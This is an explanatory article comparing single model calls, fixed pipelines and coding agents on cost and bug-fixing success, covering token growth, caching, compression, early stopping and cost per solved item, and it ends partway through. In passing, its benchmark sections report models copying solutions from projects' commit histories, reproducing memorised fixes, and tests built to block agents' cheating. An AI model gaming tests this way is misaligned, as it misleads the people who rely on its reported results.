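# Single LLM Calls versus Multi-Step Agents in Software Engineering: Cost and Quality

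## What is the difference between a single call, a fixed pipeline and an agent?

Software teams use large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text, to fix bugs, review code changes and sort security alerts. In a single call, a program sends the model one prompt and gets one answer, with no tools. In a fixed pipeline, the programmer sets the order of several calls, such as finding the faulty file, writing a fix and testing it. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it picks an action, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result, and decides whether to take another action or stop.

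These methods differ considerably in price and success rate. In an invented example, a single call costs $0.12 and fixes 30% of bugs, while an agent run costs $0.86 and fixes 70%. The agent costs about seven times as much and fixes a little over twice as many bugs. Whether it is worth the extra money depends on how much harm an unfixed bug does and whether anyone can tell a good fix from a bad one.

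### One bug report, four designs

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in its username check. The pattern that limited usernames to permitted characters ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The developers' fix, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces the dollar sign in two places in one file with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

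Suppose a team hands this bug report to a model in a single call. The model sees only the report and whatever code the programmer considers relevant. The job is easy if the prompt includes the right file, but otherwise the model has to guess what that file contains. Pasting in the whole codebase is rarely an option, because each model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (small pieces of text, often shorter than a word) it can take into account at once. The provider also bills by the token and charges more for output than for input. The programmer's main remaining control is reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. That thinking is billed as output.

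A fixed pipeline would split the job into steps, with the programmer setting their order and the model supplying their content. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes a version of Aider, an open-source coding tool, that works roughly this way. Ordinary code analysis first builds a compact map of the codebase. The model reads the map and the bug report and names the files that need changing. It then writes the edits, a program scans them for syntax errors, and the existing tests run. The test suite is a checker here, meaning whatever decides if an answer is acceptable; a human reviewer can be one too. If the model names the wrong file, the later steps work on that file unless the programmer has foreseen the mistake and written code to go back and correct it.

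In an agent, the model chooses the order of the steps as it works. The programmer builds the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and limits (papers often say "scaffold"). The harness in *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has five tools: search, read a file, edit a file, run a command, and submit. On the Django bug, an agent might search for the name of the username check, open the file, notice that two classes share the faulty pattern, try a bad username to confirm the fault, edit both lines, run the tests and submit. It could also start by writing a test. At each step the harness sends the model everything it has fetched so far, and this growing record is why loops cost more. Providers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that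 compares models, therefore splits the cost of a task into fresh input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answer.

A multi-agent system divides the work among several agents with separate roles. In SpecRover, another system Martinez and Franch describe, one agent writes a test that reproduces the fault, a reviewer agent judges the test against the bug report and gives feedback on the fix, a third agent writes the fix, and a fourth selects the patch (the change to the code) to submit. Agents in such systems often see only their own part of the work and what the others pass on. Each agent chooses its own next action within its role, but either the programmer's code or the agents themselves may decide which role acts next. Martinez and Franch found systems of both sorts.

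### Points on a scale

Martinez and Franch sorted 80 bug-fixing systems by who wrote the overall workflow, how much freedom the system has while it runs, and how many agents it contains. Systems with the least freedom use fixed execution, a strict sequence in which the model doesn't decide what comes next. In "scaffolded" execution, a human defines the stages and the permitted moves between them, and the model chooses its path within those limits. Systems with the most freedom give the model a goal and some tools, and the model works out its path as it goes. A fixed workflow can also have agents inside its stages, so the order of stages is set in advance but the model has freedom within them.

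Their scores come from the public leaderboards of SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports, as they stood in July 2025. On its best-known version, the largest group was single agents with no human-written workflow. Its 31 entries had a median score of 54.2% and a best of 73.2%. The highest score overall, 75.2%, came from a fixed workflow with several agents inside it. Systems with no agent did significantly worse than three of the agent groups, but on a smaller version of the test the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The entries also used different models and dated from different months, so these scores are poor evidence about the effect of design alone.

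The categories overlap in practice too. Within one answer, a model at high reasoning effort can propose a fix, find a flaw in it, drop it and start again, which is much of what an agent does over many turns. But a single call cannot open a file it was not given or run the code to see what it does. An agent with very little to look at behaves like a pipeline. Goedecke's *Build agents, not pipelines* gives the example of a program that summarises some information and emails the result. If there are only a few paragraphs to read, an agent with one tool for gathering and one for emailing will take the same steps a programmer would have written.

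### What the benchmarks measure

Most evidence on these designs comes from benchmarks, which are sets of items with a checker. An item is one unit of work that somebody pays for and judges, such as fixing a reported bug. The resolve rate is the share of items whose result passes the checker.

SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 items from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a bug report or request that the project's developers have already dealt with. The model gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch. To get credit, the patch must pass every test in two sets, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

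Some of the original items were unfair, because the report was vague or the tests demanded something it had not mentioned. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 items and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard benchmark for coding models. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 of the 500 that need only one or two changed lines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the set as mainly a test of simple fixes in a few well-known projects.

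In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score. It had audited 138 items that one of its older models could not solve reliably and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about one in six items across the whole benchmark. One item requires a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the report, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. The other problem was that the projects are public and models had seen the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the report and the fix when given only the identifier of the Django username item, so a single call that solves that bug may be relying on a memorized answer.

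Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to fix both faults. Each of its 1,865 items has a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on particular names, an interface that gives those names. The reference fixes average 107 lines across about four files. To keep answers out of training data, the team used code with licences that discourage commercial reuse, kept 858 items private and bought 276 more from startups. In their own tests, the best model resolved 43.6% of the 731 public items.

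That figure is out of date. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The July 2026 audit also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were still too strict, while others were too lax and let incomplete fixes through. Human reviewers picked lax tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro since February but withdrew the recommendation.

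Terminal-Bench tests agents on a wider range of work than writing patches. Each task gives an agent a command line in a container (an isolated computing environment) and an instruction, such as building the Linux kernel from source. A human-checked solution shows that the task is possible, and tests check the agent's output, which can be a database snapshot, a trained model or a formal proof. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has run those tests in a separate container and copied only the agent's output into it, to block several ways of cheating. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks with a limit of eight hours each, and the best score in late November 2026 was 67.2%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro. The benchmark compares agents with each other, so it provides little evidence on whether a single call would have been enough.

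An agent's benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the reference harness from the benchmark's makers. The same kind of switch made a smaller difference for Claude Fable 5, 83.1% against 80.4%, which is within the margins of error.

Project maintainers would also reject many changes that pass hidden tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they would have turned away about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and fixes that didn't work.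 Maintainers' judgments are noisy, however. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged, and METR scaled its scores against that baseline. Martinez and Franch cite a separate analysis in which patches that passed the tests but were wrong inflated resolve rates by 6.2 percentage points on average. A resolve rate of 70% is therefore best read as an upper limit on useful fixes when the tests are lax, but it understates them when the tests are too strict.

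### Pipelines or agents

Engineers disagree about which design to try first. In *Building effective agents*, an Anthropic guide from December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang advise starting with the simplest thing that could work. For many applications, they say, that is one good call with relevant documents and a few worked examples in the prompt. Fixed pipelines, which they call "workflows", suit tasks that split cleanly into known parts. They behave consistently, and the programmer can put a check between any two steps to find which one caused a failure. An agent costs more, and its errors can compound because each step builds on the ones before.

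Cost is also easier to forecast for a pipeline. Goedecke points out that an agent may take a few turns or a few hundred, so it can cost anywhere from a few cents to many dollars. A single call at a set reasoning effort exceeds its expected cost by perhaps ten or twenty percent. These are a practitioner's estimates, not measurements, but they are more credible because Goedecke is arguing for agents.

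Goedecke favors agents because they can find their own context. In a pipeline, someone has to work out which code the model will need before the model starts on the problem. Programmers have tried tracing which parts of the code feed into which, and indexing the codebase so that a program can fetch the passages most similar to the bug report. He thinks neither works as well as giving an agent a plain text search and a way to open files, because deciding what is relevant is often as hard as solving the problem. The Django example doesn't show this difficulty because the bug report names the faulty component. If a report says only that monthly invoices are sometimes a cent out, an agent can start at the invoice page and follow the calculation back through files that the pipeline's designer would not have thought to include.

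This seems right, but Goedecke takes it further than the evidence supports. He says nobody can build a working coding tool out of pipelines, but fixed pipelines such as Agentless have resolved a fair share of SWE-bench items. He also knows of several projects that moved from pipelines to agents and none that moved back, which is some evidence, but only from the projects one engineer knows about.

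The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Schluntz and Zhang also recommend agents when nobody can predict the steps, and Goedecke recommends pipelines when a team must keep cost within strict limits. They differ on what to do when a team is unsure. Anthropic advises adding complexity only when it measurably improves results. Goedecke would build the agent first, because it is easier to build and more likely to work, and try a cheaper pipeline against it later. Either way, the team needs a checker it trusts to find out whether its first choice was wrong.

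For very large volumes, Goedecke would use both a pipeline and agents. His example is an intelligence agency reading email, where a cheap pipeline checks every message and flags a few for agents to investigate. The weak point is the first pass, because agents never see the messages the pipeline doesn't flag.

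## Why does a multi-step run cost more, and what lowers the bill?

An agent costs more than a single call mainly because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the growing record of the run at every step. The provider charges for the whole record each time, even though nearly all of it was in the previous call.

### How the input adds up

Suppose a run starts with S tokens, which cover the instructions, the tool descriptions and the bug report. Each step then adds a tokens to the record, counting both what the model wrote and what the tool returned. The first call reads S tokens, the second reads S + a, the third reads S + 2a, and so on up to call N, which reads S + (N − 1) × a. Over the whole run the model reads this many input tokens:

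N × S + a × N(N − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because each step adds text that all later steps must reread.

The agent run in the invented example starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of its 30 steps. Because the model rereads the whole record at every step, it reads 30 × 10,000 = 300,000 tokens of starting text and 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 870,000 tokens of added text. The total is 1.17 million tokens, although the record never gets longer than 70,000. Over 60 steps, the model would read 4.14 million tokens, about three and a half times as many.

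Steps in a real run add uneven amounts of text, from a one-line confirmation to a whole file. A file also costs more the earlier the agent opens it, because each later step sends it to the model again. In a 30-step run, the agent sends a 10,000-token file 28 times if it opens the file at step 2, but only twice if it opens it at step 28.

A fixed pipeline avoids most of this growth because the programmer decides what each call receives. Three calls with 30,000 input tokens each use 90,000 in all, and the third call's input doesn't have to include everything sent to the first two.

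### What caching does to the price

Cached input costs less because the provider briefly stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them if the next call begins with exactly the same text. Storing them costs a little extra the first time. Caching suits agents well because each call repeats the previous one and adds a bit at the end.

This example uses invented prices per million tokens: $3 for fresh input, $3.75 for input that the provider also writes to the cache, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. In the 30-step run, the model writes 18,000 tokens, or 600 a step. With caching, the provider charges the write price once for each token in the record, which comes to 68,000 tokens (10,000 at the start and 2,000 for each of the 29 later calls). The other 1,102,000 input tokens are rereads at the cached price. The single call starts with a longer prompt, 30,000 tokens, because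 the programmer has to paste in code that an agent would look up for itself.

| Invented figures | Single call | Agent without caching | Agent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 30,000 tokens, $0.09 | 1,170,000 tokens, $3.51 | none |
| Cache writes | none | none | 68,000 tokens, $0.26 |
| Cached input | none | none | 1,102,000 tokens, $0.33 |
| Output | 2,000 tokens, $0.03 | 18,000 tokens, $0.27 | 18,000 tokens, $0.27 |
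| Total | $0.12 | $3.78 | $0.86 |

The agent handles about 37 times as many tokens as the single call. It costs 31 times as much without caching and about seven times as much with it. Caching therefore saves 77%, which is near the top of the range in published tests. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), which proposes a method for estimating the cost of agent-written software, cites tests by Lumer and colleagues in which caching cut agents' costs by 41 to 80% on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

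The invented prices keep the proportions of real ones. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, compared the bills for 2,848 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the company's published prices. The typical run's bill matched to within 1% if a cache write cost 1.25 times as much as fresh input and a cached read cost a tenth as much. OpenAI's prices for GPT-5, now an old model, had similar proportions. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists them as $1.25 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output, with no separate charge for cache writes. At those prices, the invented agent run would cost about $0.40 and the single call about $0.06, so the agent would still cost about seven times as much.

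According to El-Ramly, the most expensive model from one provider costs roughly a hundred times as much as the cheapest. Switching to a cheaper model can therefore save more than any of the remedies below, but it also lowers the price of a single call, so the cost ratio between the two methods stays about the same.

### Where real agents spend their tokens

Bai and colleagues measured this in real runs. Using the same harness, OpenHands, they ran each of eight models four times on each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Newer models have since replaced these, so the totals are dated, but the record still builds up the same way.

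The paper has three figures for how many times more tokens agents use than simpler coding tasks. The abstract gives a rounded 1,000 times, compared with code reasoning and code chat together. The body gives 3,500 times for a single-round reasoning task, in which a model answers one question about a piece of code without tools, and 1,200 times for a multi-round chat about code. All three compare different tasks, and most of the 3,500 comes from the size of the task, because a short puzzle needs only a short prompt. In the invented example, where both methods attempt the same bug, the multiple is 37. Bai and colleagues also call the growth of input tokens exponential, but by the formula it is quadratic, which is still steep.

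They divided the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose bills separate the four kinds of token, into phases. Exploring the code took 30% of the steps, fixing it 34%, and checking the fix 17%, with about 10% each for setting up and finishing off. Cached input was the largest cost in every phase. It has by far the lowest price per token, but the runs use so much of it that it costs more in total than output, which has the highest price.

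They also traced the cost of one 31-step run on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. The charge for rereading the record climbed slowly and steadily with each step, and the cost spiked whenever the agent added something new by opening a file, running tests or writing a script. Output made up most of the cost of the first step, when the model was planning, and of the last, when it wrote a summary. The total depends on both how many steps the run takes and what the agent chooses to look at.

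In short runs, cache writes can cost more than cached reads. Claude Code took only about 4.5 steps per task in the experiments of Weinberger and Hozez, and cache writes made up 44% of the bill, compared with 35% for cached reads and 10% for output. If a cache write costs 1.25 times the input price and a cached read costs a tenth of it, a token must be reread more than 12 times before its rereads cost more than the write, which can't happen in a five-step run.

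The starting text makes up a larger share of the cost in a short run. Weinberger and Hozez traced about 75% of total cost to the harness's instructions and tool descriptions, though they had to infer part of that breakdown because bills don't itemise it. The formula gives a similar result. In the invented example, the 10,000 starting tokens cause about 15% of the cost of a 30-step run and 39% of the cost of a 5-step run. That 5-step run would cost about $0.13, barely more than the single call. So an agent that finishes quickly is not expensive, and the seven-to-one ratio comes from the number of steps.

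The invented run sends 65 times as many tokens as it gets back, and the ratio may be higher in everyday use. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it got back.

### Dearer runs don't succeed more often

In the Bai experiment, every model tried every bug four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same bug. Differences between bugs were larger still, with the most expensive bug taking about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

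When each set of four runs was ranked by cost, success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then stopped rising. In the more expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files, so a high bill is not a sign of careful work. This is a correlation, however. An agent that misreads the bug early will probably both run long and fail, so the result doesn't show that a team could cut every run short without lowering its success rate.

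Token use also varied by model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. The models ranked in the same order by token use on the 230 bugs that all eight solved, so the gap was not simply due to harder bugs. Models that used more tokens generally solved more bugs, but Kimi-K2 had the highest cost and the lowest success rate. GPT-5's dollar costs may be slightly overstated, because the team's formula prices cached input at a fifth of the fresh price, while their quoted price list has it at a tenth.

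Runs on bugs that no model solved tended to cost more than runs on bugs that all of them solved, and experts' difficulty ratings predicted cost only weakly. A team setting a budget can therefore treat $0.86 only as an average.

### Keeping the cache valid

The discount applies only to text that matches the previous call from the first token onward. If something near the top of the prompt changes, the provider must reprocess everything after it. If a harness put the current time in the first line of the prompt, the run would incur the write price on the whole record at every step. The invented run would then cost $4.66, more than it costs without caching.

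A delay can have the same effect. The cache behind the Claude Code bills keeps text for five minutes. If the agent starts a slow test suite at step 19 and the results come back ten minutes later, the provider has to write 46,000 tokens to the cache again at step 20. This adds about $0.16 to a run that would have cost $0.86.

Keeping the cache usable takes little effort and doesn't change the model's work. A harness should keep the instructions and tool descriptions identical throughout the run, add new material only at the end, and put anything that changes, such as the time or a list of open files, after the stable text. It should also avoid switching models partway through, because the new model has no cached copy of the run's history and the provider will charge full price for the first reading.

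### Shortening what the agent reads

A more obvious way to lower the bill is to give the agent less to read. Many tools trim test logs and search results before they reach the model, and their makers advertise the percentage of tokens removed, but that percentage can be misleading. Agarwal and colleagues cite a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%.

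Both figures come from Weinberger and Hozez, who gave Claude Code 103 tasks drawn from six open-source projects and one artificial codebase. They used three models and ran each task with plain Claude Code and with three add-ons that reduce text. The most aggressive add-on replaced raw search results with a ranked and grouped digest. It cut tool output from 5.62 million to 3.46 million tokens, and the agent completed about as many tasks, 97.5% with the add-on and 96.2% without it. The bill still rose by between 2.8% and 11.3%.

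Shorter search results did not lower the total cost, for two reasons. Tool output accounted for only 3.3% of the cost in these short runs, so removing 38.4% of it could save little more than 1%. The agents also took slightly more steps, averaging 4.69 compared with 4.46 for plain Claude Code. They made their first edit about one step later and went back to searching more often afterwards. The added diagnosis and testing cost several times what the shorter search results saved.

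Agarwal and colleagues attribute the rise to agents rereading what the add-on had removed. Weinberger and Hozez call these patterns only associations. One reason to prefer their more cautious reading is that, on the smallest model, 87 of 100 tasks lost less than 0.1% of their tool output, so nearly all of the reduction came from a few tasks with very long output. The add-on also did other things, such as suggesting files to open, so the missing text may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result shows that the number of tokens removed is a poor guide to money saved.

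The results for the other two add-ons support the same point. One removed almost nothing and saved 2.7%. The other, Headroom, a program that sits between the agent and the provider, raised the bill by 48.4% in Claude Code. In a smaller test with OpenAI's Codex, it lowered the estimated cost by 12.5% but more than tripled the time each task took.

Compressing tool results can save more in long runs. In the invented 30-step run, tool results make up about 38% of the bill, compared with 3.3% in the Claude Code runs. Removing 38.4% of them would lower the cost from $0.86 to $0.73. But if the agent needed four extra steps to recover something the compressed version left out, the cost would return to $0.86.

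Compression can also make a task fail. In an early round of the same experiments, every real failure with compression on happened because the agent sent its search results straight into a command that counted them, and the command counted the lines of the compressed digest instead. In a separate test, a model had one call to fix each of 40 Go bugs. Compressing the code in the prompt cut the cost by 59%, but the number of fixes that could be applied fell from 27 to 15. The model had to quote exactly the lines it wanted to replace, and compression had altered or dropped them.

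Another way to lower the bill is to have a model summarise the history once it gets long, as some harnesses do. Suppose that after step 20 of the invented run the model condenses 40,000 tokens of history into 4,000. The summary costs about $0.08, mostly for output. The last ten steps then cost about $0.10 less, because each one rereads 36,000 fewer tokens. The net saving is about $0.02, and a single extra step to reopen a forgotten file would cancel it. Summarising is worthwhile in much longer runs, and it's unavoidable when the history no longer fits in the context window, but it saves little in a run of ordinary length that already has good caching.

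Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, tested this kind of trimming on agents that look for security holes in C and C++ programs, running the same ten tasks in four harnesses. They used AgentDiet, which has a cheaper model remove stale material from the history. With Codex, the total cost fell by 26% and the success rate stayed at 80%. With OpenCode, the agent still solved all ten tasks, but the cost rose by 31%. With each of the other two harnesses, the agent solved one task fewer, and the cost fell by 43% with one and rose by 20% with the other.

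Lu and colleagues tested three further efficiency methods in the same way. Of 160 pairs of runs with and without a method, only 39 (24.4%) succeeded both times and cost less with the method. One or both runs failed in 69 pairs, but even among the 91 pairs in which both succeeded, fewer than half were cheaper with the method. The researchers ran each combination only once, so any single comparison could be luck.

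Lian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-AGILE*, condense only the model's reasoning. Their agent writes a short digest of its reasoning at each step. The harness replaces older reasoning with these digests but keeps the full reasoning for the last few steps, along with every action and result. This needs no separate summarising call, but each replacement changes the record a few steps back, so the provider can't reuse its cached copy of the most recent steps. The method resolved 24.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best result for models of its small size (about 8 billion parameters). Lian and colleagues had to train the model to work this way, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial models.

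### Stopping sooner

The last steps of a run have the highest input costs. In the invented example, the first call reads 10,000 tokens and the thirtieth reads 68,000. Ending the run after 20 steps instead of 30 would cut its cost by 39%, to $0.52, but it is hard to tell which runs can end early.

The crudest way to lower the bill is a fixed limit on steps. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EET* on SWE-bench Verified. They stopped each agent at the 25th percentile of step counts from earlier runs, with one extension allowed up to the median. This cut the cost by 41.4% on average, but the resolve rate fell by 10.7 percentage points.

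Their own method, EET ("experience-driven early termination"), stops runs more selectively. It starts with a store of 207 bugs from a related benchmark. For each bug that an agent fixed, the store holds a summary of the bug, the key steps of the fix and the reasons for confidence in it. When a new bug comes in, EET shows the model the stored case with the most similar description. Each time the agent edits code or runs a test, the model rates its confidence that the fix is good enough, and the harness ends the run if the rating is high. In systems that write several candidate fixes and pick one, EET also rates each candidate. It stops the system from writing more if the rating is high enough that no more are needed, or so low that the agent probably can't fix the bug.

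Guo and colleagues tested EET on three bug-fixing systems, each with two models. It cut costs by 31.8% on average, with a range of 19.3% to 55.1%. The resolve rate never fell by more than 0.2 points, and it rose by more than 7 for Agentless, a fixed pipeline. The fixed limit doesn't work on Agentless, which has no open-ended loop to stop early, so the two methods' averages cover different systems. On the four system-model combinations where both methods apply, EET saved about 26%, compared with 41.4% for the limit, and the resolve rate hardly changed.

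The team also tested each part of the method separately, using one agent and one model. The stopping rule alone cut the cost by 58.9%, but the resolve rate fell by 10.4 points, about as much as with a fixed limit. With the past cases alone, the run cost 3.1% more than the plain agent. So the stopping rule reduces the cost, and the past cases keep it from stopping good runs.

The store came mostly from the same Python projects as the test, so the savings might not carry over to other projects. On 50 bugs from projects not in the store, EET still cut the cost from $12.70 to $9.60 with no change in the number solved. That is a small sample, and the agent solved only 14% of those bugs with or without EET. A team with no history of its own would also have to build a store first.

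When an agent seems stuck, some harnesses restart it from scratch instead of just ending the run. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show why restarting can lower the success rate even if the warning signs are reliable. The agent may be working on a hard bug, and a fresh attempt, with less of the budget left, may be even less likely to succeed. In their mathematical example, a warning system that is right 90% of the time can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending only on how likely the new attempt is to succeed.

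Their experiments with restarts on 19 bugs in the Python maths library SymPy were discouraging. With one model, restarting after 16 calls seemed to raise success by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt on one bug. With another model, it lowered success by 42.29 points. Stopping early certainly saves money, but restarting spends the savings on another attempt that may fail.

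### Choosing a cheaper harness

The harness sets the length of the starting text, what the tools return and whether the cache stays valid, so the same model can cost very different amounts in different harnesses. Lu and colleagues ran three harnesses on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same ten security tasks. OpenCode succeeded on all ten for $8.58, EnIGMA on five for $21.06, and Cybench on five for $49.34. They suspect that EnIGMA and Cybench cost more because both cut off old history, which forces the agent to redo its analysis and makes less use of the cache. Part of the gap must come from the failures, since failed runs tend to be long. Agarwal and colleagues cite a comparison without that problem, in which the cost of one finished feature varied about 2.5-fold across harnesses with the same model and review standard.

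A harness can cost less to run if it starts with fewer tokens, for example by leaving out unused tool descriptions. Halving the 10,000 starting tokens would save about 7% on the hypothetical 30-step run and 19% on a 5-step run, so trimming is most worthwhile for short jobs.

On longer jobs, reducing the number of steps is the better way to lower the bill. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compares agents that can use only shell commands with agents that work through Python. The Python agents used fewer tokens, mainly because they needed fewer steps. *FlowPlan* (2026) compares several token-saving methods and similarly finds that cutting out repeated interactions saved more than shrinking the context with a lot of extra processing.

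Lu and colleagues designed a tool on the same principle. An agent tracing a security hole usually reads a function, then the code that calls it, then a variable's definition, making a new model call each time. Their tool can return these related pieces together, and it saves the connections it finds so the agent doesn't have to work them out again. On 20 tasks, it cut the cost by 18.0% with Codex and 23.7% with OpenCode, while success rates held steady.

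A team that doesn't want to change harnesses can put a controller around the one it has. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *TokenEconomizer* that agents repeatedly incur the same avoidable costs over a series of tasks in the same project. Their controller reduces those repeated costs. It lowered the average token cost by 18.4 to 30.9% across Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, with similar task success.

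Moving to a cheaper harness may not reduce quality much. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, paired three harnesses with three models on 65 tasks of speeding up slow software, and ran each pairing three times. The harnesses' average scores differed by at most 3.3 points out of 100, which could be chance, while changing the model moved the score by up to 12.7 points. This may not hold for every harness, because in the study by Lu and colleagues the harness seemed to determine whether the agent solved ten tasks or five. Zhang and colleagues tested only mature general-purpose tools, and a team choosing among tools of that kind can reasonably pick the cheapest.

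## How can cost and quality be compared fairly?

Resolve rate and price per token are the figures teams see most often, but either one can mislead on its own. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a public results page for 50 of the SWE-bench Verified bugs, lists three entries that each solved 54%. But running all 50 bugs cost $259 with o4-mini, $389 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $1,600 with Claude Opus 4.1, before any caching discount.

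Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a run uses. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested one model, Kimi K3, in one harness on five bugs. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost per bug by 3.6 to 6.5, although the price per token stayed the same. The median cost also ranged from $0.11 for one bug to $1.16 for another.

### The Pareto frontier

A fairer comparison reports both cost per item and resolve rate for methods that attempted the same items. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method beats on both measures. In the invented example, the single call and the agent are both on the frontier, because the single call is cheaper and the agent fixes more bugs. A method that cost $1.00 per item and fixed 60% of bugs would not be on it, because the agent costs less and fixes more.

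The figures below come from *Robo-SWE* (Haratian, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), which uses 236 bug reports and requests from 28 open-source robotics projects. Each setup ran three times on every item, with the Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex.

| Setup | Cost per attempt | Resolve rate | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.10 | 45.8% | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | $0.23 | 52.5% | yes |
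| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | $0.43 | 54.1% | yes, but a mixture beats it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.47 | 56.5% | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.24 | 51.4% | no |

A team could send one item in six to Sol at medium effort and the rest to Opus. It would pay $0.43 an item on average, the same as for Sol at maximum effort, and could expect to solve 55.8% of items instead of 54.1%. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) includes such mixtures when drawing the frontier, which removes points like Sol at maximum effort.

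The costs in the table differ much more than the resolve rates. The 95% interval for Opus, 50.7% to 62.4%, overlaps the interval for every other setup, so the order of the middle rows could be due to chance.

Astra's poor results may also be specific to this kind of work. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents build new software after asking a client about missing requirements. Astra cost $5.39 per task there, compared with $11.03 for Claude Fable 5.1, and met slightly more of the individual requirements (88.5% versus 86.7%).

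### Cost per solved item

A team still has to choose among the methods on the frontier. Cost per solved item helps by combining cost and quality into one figure. It is total spending, including spending on failed attempts, divided by the number of items solved.

Suppose an attempt costs c to run and r to check, and succeeds with probability p. The team keeps trying until the checker accepts a result, and earlier failures don't change the odds. The first attempt costs c + r. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the team is back where it started, with the same expected cost still ahead. So the expected cost E satisfies

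E = (c + r) + (1 − p) × E

which gives

E = (c + r)/p

In the invented example, if checking is free, a solved bug costs $0.12/0.30 = $0.40 with the single call and $0.86/0.70 = $1.23 with the agent. If a person has to review every attempt at $10 each, a solved bug costs $10.12/0.30 = $33.73 with the single call and $10.86/0.70 = $15.51 with the agent. The agent is cheaper in the second case because it needs fewer reviews, averaging 1.4 attempts per solved bug compared with 3.3 for the single call.

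The two methods cost the same when (0.12 + r)/0.30 = (0.86 + r)/0.70, which makes r about $0.44. That pays for about 26 seconds of reading by an engineer who costs $60 an hour.

The cost of checking can also change which real system is cheaper. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran several setups on 300 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 76.7% at $0.52 per bug, or $0.68 per solved bug. Mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness, solved 65.7% with Qwen-3.5 Plus at $0.10 per bug, or $0.16 per solved bug. By the formula, Claude Code becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $2.40. In the robotics results, Sonnet 5.5 has the lowest cost per solved item when checking is free ($0.22, against $0.83 for Opus 5.5), but Opus is cheaper with an assumed $10 review ($18.53, against $22.05 for Sonnet).

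Cost per solved item also leaves out the bugs that stay unfixed. In the invented example, trying each of 100 bugs once costs $12 with the single call, which fixes 30, and $86 with the agent, which fixes 70. The agent's 40 extra fixes cost $74, or $1.85 each. If a fix is worth $50 to the team, the agent is the better choice even if checking is free, despite its higher cost per solved bug.

### When retrying stops working

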